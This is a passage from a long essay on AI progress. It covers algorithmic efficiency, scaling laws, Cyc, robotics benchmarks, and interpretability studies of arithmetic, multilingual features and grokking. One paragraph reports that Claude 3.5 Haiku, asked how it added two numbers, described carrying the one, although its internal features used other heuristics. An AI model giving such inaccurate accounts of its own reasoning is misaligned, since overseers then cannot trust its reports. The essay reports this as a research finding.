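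Training models of different sizes revealed much of the missing gain. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, a modern transformer's advantage over one that lacked four later improvements hardly changed with size.

The other change that mattered more at large scale was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Influential advice from 2020 had led developers to use too much of any extra computing power for bigger models and too little for more text. In 2022 another team found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The mistake did little harm in small models but more in large ones.

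Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the scale of notable models in 2023. Because gains multiply, the table gives each gain's share of the total doublings. The total gain was 3,360-fold, or about 11.7 doublings, and the transformer supplied about 8.5 of them.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
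| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| **Total** | **3,360 times** | **100%** |

Two ideas therefore account for 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. This looks much more like Yudkowsky's picture than Hanson's, and they describe long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture.

The 352 is the least certain number in the table. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic, because the LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation the estimate is for. Over that range, a small error in the slope makes a large difference. If the transformer's lead grows tenfold with one slope, it grows almost eighteenfold with a slope a quarter steeper. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference in slope by 25 per cent either way, the two ideas still accounted for most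 of the gain. But LSTMs might scale better than the experiments showed, because nobody has spent years tuning large ones as developers have with transformers.

### Better data

The table leaves out improvements in training data, which may be large. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of published model designs and text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, while newer designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their oldest design, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the biggest change in architecture, the move to transformers. The result is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that later design changes added fairly little at small scale.

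The oldest collection consisted of web pages that enough Reddit users had voted for. The newest drew on a much larger part of the web, and its makers trained a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. This work looks more like the accumulation Hanson expects than a deep insight. However, Patel and Han trained only small models. They suspect careful selection matters less for large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from both good and bad text.

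Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay on where the gains in large language models (LLMs) came from. Seven years later, a program called nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about a 600th of the price. The essay's tentative breakdown of this drop is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses, but they show how several moderate gains can multiply into a dramatic fall in price.

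### How fast algorithms improve

The sixfold yearly gain used earlier to convert an insight into years of progress comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Because models score close to full marks on most tests within a year or two, Ho and colleagues placed 38 tests and 179 models on a single scale of ability. They used three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much ability rises with training computation when the methods stay the same. They attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data.

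The sixfold figure is a central estimate. The separate families gave yearly gains of about 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range of uncertainty ran from no gain to 50 times. Other estimates differ as widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives gains of 16 to 60 times a year for matching an ability that an earlier model already had. Matching an ability can be easier than reaching a new level, partly because developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model then looks very efficient if the larger model's computation isn't counted.

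All these yearly rates can also reflect growth in computing power rather than a stream of new ideas. Suppose the transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Developers who switched in 2018 and then only made their models larger would seem to have made their algorithms ten times as efficient by 2025, or almost 40 per cent more efficient every year, even though the switch was their only new idea.

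The same models can appear to improve rapidly or not at all, depending on what they are compared with. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each word. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept making such models larger without changing the design, their efficiency would grow by 63 per cent a year relative to the LSTM but stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

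The distortion is smaller when developers compare each model with the previous year's. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company uses 10 units of computing power one year and 30 the next, and the older methods would have needed 100 units to match the new model, so its methods seem to have become about 3.3 times as efficient. With only 10 units, the new methods might match what the old ones could do with 25, which makes them 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed scale. Most of the measured gain is real in this example, but companies would have to publish such comparisons to show whether the same is true of their own gains.

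### Progress since 2024

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. McCandlish added that outsiders usually overestimate how much computation the training used. If they do, they will also underestimate how much algorithms contributed.

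These statements matter because Gundlach and colleagues' analysis stops at 2023. If abilities have recently grown much faster than training runs, developers must have found other improvements that work at roughly the same scale, since the transformer's growing benefit depends on larger training runs. Epoch AI had already noticed that abilities were rising without much growth in training computation, and thought better data was a more likely explanation than ideas whose value depends on scale.

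Kaplan's claim leaves open how many new ideas there were. In a 2025 statement quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and very occasionally 10 times. About thirteen gains of 1.2 times multiply to a tenfold gain, so the small gains matter more in total only if a company finds more than about thirteen of them for each tenfold one. Amodei did not say whether companies do. The essay also suggests that he counted some work on new hardware as algorithmic progress.

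Reasoning models are probably the best recent example of a large insight. Developers train them to work through a problem at length before answering, and one estimate is that this helped the early ones as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have. At a sixfold yearly rate, that is about 1.3 years of progress. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that progress on a different measure, based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

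The estimated change looks like an increase in the rate of progress rather than a single jump. Its connection with reasoning models is uncertain because it came several months before they became common. Ho and colleagues' method also detected a speed-up in 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

### Large insights that pay off slowly

Even the transformer was not a very large discontinuity when it arrived. Estimates of its advantage over the LSTM in computational efficiency, at roughly the scale of 2017 models, range from 20-fold to 77-fold. Developers were increasing the computation used for notable models about 4.1-fold a year, so the switch was equivalent to two to three years of that growth. Much of its value came later, as developers built larger models.

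Computing power grew about ten-million-fold over the decade, far more than the 22,000-fold estimate for algorithms. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008. Nobody has shown that such a program is impossible, but the insights people found needed enormous amounts of computing power to be useful.

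*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI's ability only as far as the available computing power allows. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, but its algorithms can make good use of only 50. Making the algorithms a hundred times as good would only double what its AI can do, the same as making them twice as good, and the rest of the gain would come only as the company added computers. Real algorithms are probably less constrained, but the example shows how a sudden discovery can produce gradual progress.

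A large insight can also need many smaller ones. Patel and Han point out that training often failed as models grew, because the adjustments to the network became unstable or the machines ran out of memory. Much of the research since 2019 went into removing such obstacles. This research made larger models possible without making small ones much more efficient, so it hardly appears in measurements of computing power saved. In the table, the transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain, but developers could not have obtained that gain without being able to train transformers at the scale of 2023. There is no single correct way to divide the credit between improvements that depend on each other. The history therefore fits Hanson's view that big ideas need many small matching ones, even if Gundlach and colleagues have measured the transformer's advantage correctly.

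Researchers may also fail to recognize a large insight early. If its benefit is small in a cheap experiment, they have to run an expensive one to learn how much it helps. Perhaps partly for this reason, researchers took about two years to correct the error in balancing model size and data.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* nevertheless treats this history as weak evidence for a sudden jump after a future change of architecture. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the better balance of model size and data, have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018. If researchers needed so little time to approach the limits of transformers, they might do the same with a new design. The essay predicts that this design will need little computing power and no human-written training data, which would remove two of the main causes of delay.

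That expectation is speculative, but a jump does not depend on it. The transformer's benefit grew over several years partly because developers had not yet built the computers to exploit it. Those computers now exist, so an equally large insight today might bring its benefit much faster, provided it did not need years of refinement first.

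## What one trainable architecture came to cover, and how smoothly it improved

In 1984, decades before the transformer, Doug Lenat started Cyc to hand-code the knowledge he thought AI lacked. Hanson defended the project in 2008, and language models have since shown which parts of Lenat's reasoning were right.

### Cyc and the facts nobody writes down

Lenat's team entered facts into Cyc that are so obvious people rarely state them. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) explained why he did not expect a machine to learn such things by reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. Change "feared" to "advocated" and it means the demonstrators. Lenat argued that statistics about which words occur together can't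 determine who "they" are, because a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators. A machine would therefore already need the kind of knowledge it was supposed to get from reading. His solution was to write a million facts and rules by hand, after which Cyc would start learning for itself in the mid-1990s.

Hanson agreed with Lenat that architecture is overrated. He also expected that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import what Cyc had, since no other collection was nearly as large. Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost nothing worth importing. He suggested replacing every English name in Cyc with a random string of letters and seeing what the program could still do. He said it might still understand "four" but would know nothing about the real world. By 2011 Hanson accepted that Cyc did not learn fast, and wondered whether it had too little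 content or the wrong kind.

*Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) reports that Cyc eventually held about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build, but the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. By about 2020, language models could answer around nine in ten questions on a standard set of sentences like the one about the police. They had learned to do so from statistics, though of a far richer kind than Lenat had in mind. Hardly any text says that people must be awake to eat, but in many stories people wake up and then have breakfast, and a network that picks up this pattern gets better at predicting the next word.

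Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, argued that Cyc was still useful. ChatGPT had answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Cyc can list every step behind an answer and the source of each fact, so they proposed combining it with language models. Language models have become much more reliable since then, but their reasoning is still harder to check than Cyc's.

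The computer scientist Richard Sutton had already generalized from cases like this in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods which benefit from more computing power keep beating methods that rely on human expertise. An article on Econlib finds the same pattern in games, language and vision, but adds that people still contribute a good deal, for instance by rating a model's answers to teach it which ones are helpful.

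The results support both Hanson and Yudkowsky only in part. As Yudkowsky would have expected, one general learner acquired the knowledge that Cyc's staff had tried to type in. But it needed a large part of everything people have written, and far more computing power than he thought necessary. I think Hanson was right that content would matter a great deal, but wrong about how machines would get it.

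### How a transformer works

A transformer that writes text predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and repeats the process. To make each prediction, it turns every token so far into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two stages. In the first, called attention, the network calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are to each token and mixes information from the relevant ones into that token's list. In the second, a smaller network processes each list separately. After the last layer, the transformer gives every possible next token a probability.

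Suppose that when the transformer processes "feared", it gives "police" a relevance score of 2 and "demonstrators" a score of 0, and that we ignore the other words. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 7.4 and 1. It then divides each result by their total, so "police" gets 88 per cent of the weight and "demonstrators" 12 per cent. The scores come from training, not hand-written rules. Backpropagation adjusts the connections that produce them so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

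This procedure works on any series of lists of numbers, whether or not they represent words. In 2020 researchers at Google cut pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and fed the squares to a transformer as if they were words. A picture 224 pixels wide and high becomes a series of 196 squares. A protein already resembles a text because it is a chain of amino acids, mostly of twenty kinds. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements, relied heavily on attention but also had parts designed specially for the geometry of molecules.

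These programs shared a design, but developers trained each one on its own kind of data, so an image model of this sort contains no knowledge of proteins. The programs are evidence that one way of learning works for many subjects, which is a weaker claim than that one trained model can handle them all.

### From writing text to moving a robot

Robot control is a harder test, because the same model that writes text now also moves the machine. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces how this happened. In 2022 Google's SayCan used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but other software had to carry them out. In 2023 Google trained RT-2, a language model with vision, on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 could output gripper positions directly, though its largest version managed only one to three commands a second. In September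 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model that briefly led a robotics benchmark, ahead of models built for robots.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of general models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

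The language model's contribution to such a success depends on what else is controlling the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot.

Language models now hold the top two places on an index kept by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ahead of every design made specifically for robots. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) also reports that a language model's coding skill usually predicts its rating on the index, with a rank correlation of 0.81, which suggests that a general ability carries over to robot control. But GPT-6.2 Astra is far better at controlling robots than its coding scores predict, and Playground suspects that OpenAI trained it on robot control, though it can't show this from public results.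 If so, part of the gain came from giving a general model specialized training.

General models are also slow. On a set of real robots, the best one completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in fees. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, attributes the delay between commands to the models' slow processing and to internet speeds. Williams quotes a researcher who doubts that such models will take over robotics, because they react too slowly to sudden changes. The models are also too large to run on board, so a robot would probably still need a small onboard model in case it lost its connection.

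### Hurricanes

The leading model in hurricane forecasting was trained specifically for weather. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that as of early September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths five days ahead up to 30 per cent more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the model can give an extra day of warning. In predicting storms' strength, it only matched the official forecasts, and the best results came from a method that combines several good models and corrects their habitual errors.

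As Hurricane Isaias approached Florida that October, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall three days ahead, to within a few hours. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, Lowry (2026) ranks other AI weather models second and traditional models, which calculate the weather from equations of physics, a distant third. One storm is weak evidence, but the result resembles what happened to Cyc, in that a learned model beat carefully built human knowledge, although this model was a specialist. The win is also only partial, because AI weather models usually learn from reconstructions of past weather that physics-based models helped to make.

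These comparisons didn't include a general language model, so they don't measure how far behind one would be. It would probably do badly without help, since text contains very little of the numerical detail a forecast depends on. But it could run DeepMind's model and explain the result.

### A formula for improvement

Transformers improve so regularly with size that researchers can fit a formula, known as a scaling law, to their errors. The team that corrected the balance between model size and training text in 2022 published this one:

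L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters (adjustable connections), and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it learns from more text. The 1.69 is constant and represents the part of human writing that no model of this kind could predict, however large. e^(−L) is the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token.

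| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Predicted error | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 | 11% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16% |

Each row takes about a hundred times as much computation as the one above. The first hundredfold increase lowers the error by 0.25 and the second by only 0.12, and the error doesn't drop suddenly at any size. Other researchers have since estimated somewhat different constants from the same data, but their curve has the same shape.

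The formula describes how models improve with size, not with time, so a company can still jump ahead by building a much larger model. OpenAI did this in 2020 with GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 had the year before. In comments on Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo Zero, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that GPT-3 owed its improvement mainly to size, and later estimated that it had been a year or two ahead of everyone else. That lead was real, but small compared with the discontinuities in AI Impacts' survey.

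### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Even when a model's error falls smoothly, some abilities can seem to appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They listed dozens of examples, including three-digit arithmetic, in which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved steeply.

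A year later Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, as in Kremer's O-ring model. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the task 12 per cent of the time (0.90^20). At 95 per cent per step it succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent of the time. Raising accuracy per step by a tenth therefore makes success on the whole task almost seven times as likely. When Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 models partial credit for sums that were nearly right, the sudden gains in arithmetic became gradual. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

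This removes one reason for thinking that large models acquire some new mechanism at a particular size. The jump still matters, because someone who needs all 20 steps done gets little from a model that usually fails at one of them. But a forecaster who tracked accuracy per step and knew which steps the task would need could have predicted the jump.

A sudden gain is more convincing if it also shows up under a different kind of measurement. The 2024 speed-up passes this test fairly well, since it appears both on Ho and colleagues' scale and in the length of tasks that AI can complete. However, it was an increase in the rate of improvement rather than a sudden jump in capability.

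Robot control in late 2026 is the best recent candidate for a sudden jump. On Playground's index, the top model's odds of outscoring a fixed rival grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. The share of Playground's tasks that the best model completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in that year, then to 43 per cent in the same three months. At the earlier rates, the three-month gains would have taken about two and a half years on the first measure and two and a quarter on the second, both far below ten years. The jump also came from more than one advance, since Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, from rival companies, supplied most of it within eight days of each other.

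The gain appears on physical robots too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes sixteen tasks for a two-armed robot, with thirty attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

But all of these figures depend on finished tasks, so they can't rule out Schaeffer's explanation. Many of the 143 failures may have come closer and closer to an unfolded shirt. In the humanoid test, GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points on complete successes but by only 13.5 when unfinished work earned partial credit.

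### Many services or one model?

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler forecast that advanced AI would consist of many services, each with a narrow task and often from a different company. One service might translate, another might plan, and others would develop and test new services. Learning a task would be a separate service from doing it. People could also order an AI that pursued goals of its own, but progress would not depend on it.

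In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson quoted two critics of the forecast. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that separate services would come first, because structured systems need less computing power. But he expected a single system to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build it, since networks trained on a whole task had already beaten systems that people had divided into parts. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued that many complex tasks don't split neatly. He thought it would be more efficient to merge services that need similar abilities, and that combining separate services to do something new would itself take a broad understanding of the world.

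Hanson replied that people have long overestimated how large firms would grow. Firms tend to make whatever needs close coordination with their main work and buy the rest, and he expected AI systems to keep a lot of internal structure for similar reasons.

Shah and Ngo were right about work with language. One model now translates, writes programs, describes pictures and answers legal questions, tasks people once expected to buy as separate services. Ngo's reason explains this well, because translating a contract and summarizing it both require understanding it. It also explains why hurricane forecasting has stayed separate, since predicting a storm's path uses hardly anything a language model learns from text.

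Drexler was right about more than his critics allowed. Developers still mostly train a model in one process and then give customers a fixed copy, much as he separated learning from doing. In the humanoid test, for example, the models improved by writing notes and code, while their networks stayed the same. General models also call on search engines, calculators and robot controllers, which are services in his sense. Developers often divide a large job among a team of AI agents, but the agents are usually copies of one model with different instructions, so only the work is modular, not the ability behind it.

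A better general model can improve every service built on it at once, whereas a better calculator helps only with sums. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's expectation that no single improvement would add much. The benefit can still be very uneven across tasks. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot-control rating rose by only 70 points. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose much less, from 79 to 86, while the robot-control rating rose by 317 points.

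## What a trained network contains: shared mechanisms or many separate skills

A network with a uniform design can still learn many separate skills, just as people can use the same general ability to learn both reading and cooking. If a trained network contains one general mechanism, improving that mechanism should help with every task, but if it contains many separate skills, further training can improve some of them and leave others nearly unchanged.

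### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn in separate pieces called quanta, each a skill or fact that a network either has or lacks. In this model, networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. The frequencies fall steeply, with the kth most common quantum used at a rate proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number that depends on the data.

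Suppose that every skill removes the same amount of error whenever a prediction needs it. A network with the n most common skills still makes the errors that the remaining skills would remove, so its removable error is proportional to the total frequency of those missing skills. That total is close to the area under the curve x^−(α+1) from n onwards, which is n^−α/α. The removable error therefore falls roughly as n^−α. The table shows the result when α is 0.5.

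| Skills learned | Use of the last skill, compared with the first | Removable error left, compared with 100 skills |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/1,000 | 100% |
| 400 | 1/8,000 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 1/64,000 | 25% |

When a network with 100 skills learns one more, it may go from failing to succeeding at that skill, but its remaining average error falls by only about 0.5 per cent. Many small, sudden gains can therefore add up to a smooth scaling law.

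Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles. In each puzzle, a network was given a row of 100 ones and zeros and had to decide whether three particular positions held an odd or even number of ones. The positions differed between puzzles, and some puzzles came up far more often than others. The error on each puzzle stayed level and then dropped sharply, while the average error across all puzzles fell smoothly. This shows the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the separate skills into the data.

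The pattern is less clear in language models. In a family of models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, the error on some words dropped at one particular model size, but the error on most words fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that words in the second group depend on several skills. This explanation makes their theory hard to refute, because any gradual improvement could be a series of small jumps, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also estimate that α is only about 0.083 for these models. At that value, halving the removable error would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

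Newer evidence from real text is stronger. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the error on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A token's error typically stayed high, fell over a fairly short stretch of training and then levelled off. It fell at about the same point in independent runs. When they combined one typical drop with the distribution of times at which the drops occurred, they closely reproduced the smooth curve of overall error. They also gave a model more of the text it was ready to learn from, which made its error fall 11 per cent faster. However, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's error to pick out its main drop, so they may have missed smaller improvements. They also did not show that each drop was a separate skill.

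The theory's weakest assumption is probably that skills are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the theory largely ignores how skills build on one another, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If several skills depend on the same missing component, a network could gain them all at once when it learns that component, and the jump would be larger than the theory predicts. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also says the theory usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training.

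A smooth average can also hide jumps that matter, because it weights each skill by how often text requires it, not by its value. Recognizing that two medicines are dangerous together might affect one word in many millions, but a hospital would care a great deal about when a model learned to do it. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast such an ability if they could estimate how often it helps predict the training text.

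### How language models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a general mechanism, because the column method that children learn works for any pair of numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models and instead found what they call a "bag of heuristics". Given "226 − 68 =", a model uses many neurons (the simplest units of a network) that each respond to a simple pattern. One neuron becomes active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range a little more likely. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. The model gives the correct answer, 158, because many such neurons together make it the most likely.

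In the model the researchers studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most of its arithmetic. They could match 91 per cent of these neurons to a simple rule. When they silenced the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums to which it applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. The rules developed gradually during training, with no sign that an exact method ever replaced them.

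These models processed a number such as 226 as one token, without the separate digits that the column method needs. Models that process one digit at a time might learn a different method. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that other studies have found more orderly procedures and that there is no unified account yet. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) argues that models use heuristics to compare quantities too, but allows that the same model may also contain an exact method.

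A narrow rule can still be useful in many places. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable idea. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another applied the rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

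The feature for adding 6 and 9 is narrow, but the model uses it in many different tasks. It was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in lists of academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. For that journal, the year is the volume number plus 1959, so the answer was 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

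### Planets without gravity

A network can also predict extremely well without learning the law behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it slightly further to output the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Each of five samples of solar systems produced a different, nonsensical formula, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

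They found something similar with the board game Othello. They took a network that could predict legal moves and trained it to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The network had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

The orbit result depended partly on how the researchers presented the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training. A network given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the whole ellipse, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits. A network given only the last two represented the force, as Isaac Newton did.

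Both networks had therefore learned something more compact than a bag of heuristics, at least for these simplified orbits. But the network with the longer context predicted better, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen Kepler's description over Newton's. Liu and colleagues were also able to read the force from inside the Newtonian network only because they knew what to look for.

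### The same idea in three languages

The best evidence for shared mechanisms comes from models that use several languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features for "small" and for "opposite" in all three languages, along with separate features that determined the language of the answer. The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using, so the shared features did affect its answers.

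Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different alphabets. The sharing was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. English was still privileged, roughly as the default language for answers. These findings are limited because the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and it works through a simplified copy of the model. But *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) also reports highly similar features across languages in models trained on different mixtures of languages, with language-specific parts that produce the final words.

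Some neurons seem specific to one language. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes tests on 17 models. Disabling the neurons most important for Chinese impaired the models' Chinese more than their English in all 17, but the matching test for English gave less consistent results. The results also depended on whether the researchers chose neurons by how strongly they responded to a language or by how much they affected the model's error.

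### From memorizing to a rule

Grokking is the clearest case of a network moving from memorizing many separate facts to learning one general rule. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small networks that learned tables of arithmetic, such as addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks trained on part of a table and began to get the rest right only long after they had memorized that part.

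In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. It represented numbers as positions around circles and added them by rotation, which works for every sum in the table. They found that this method developed gradually while the network was still failing on unseen sums. Its success rate on those sums rose suddenly only late in training, as the network removed what it had memorized.

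Grokking happens only under some conditions. *Generalization or Memorization* (2025) lists network size, the amount of data and the strength of weight decay as critical. Weight decay steadily weakens a network's connections during training, which can favour one compact rule over thousands of memorized answers.

Large language models may go through something similar. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that a model's general abilities can improve sharply after it has memorized its training data, as it finds more knowledge that different examples share. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that developers might use this as they run out of new text. But most of what people write does not follow one exact rule, as a clock-face table does. Nikankin and colleagues saw heuristics accumulate without such a change even in ordinary arithmetic, which does have exact rules.

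### Neurons for different kinds of thinking

Researchers have also looked for specialized neurons in language models, much as neuroscientists look for specialized regions in the brain. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1 per cent of neurons had the most effect on the answer. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9 per cent for two tasks of the same kind and 3.0 per cent for two tasks of different kinds.

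Disrupting the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks of the same kind, but by only 2.5 points on tasks of a different kind. The separation was sharpest for language. Without their most important language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but largely kept their ability to reason, much like some people with aphasia.

Nobody designed this division, since all six models are built from uniform layers. Han and colleagues suggest it arises because training on one kind of problem would otherwise disturb what the network has learned about another. They see a close match with the brain, though for many of the tasks they had no direct evidence of which brain network people use. They also assumed that formal reasoning depends on the multiple-demand network, but *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) cites recent evidence that people have a separate network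 for abstract logic.

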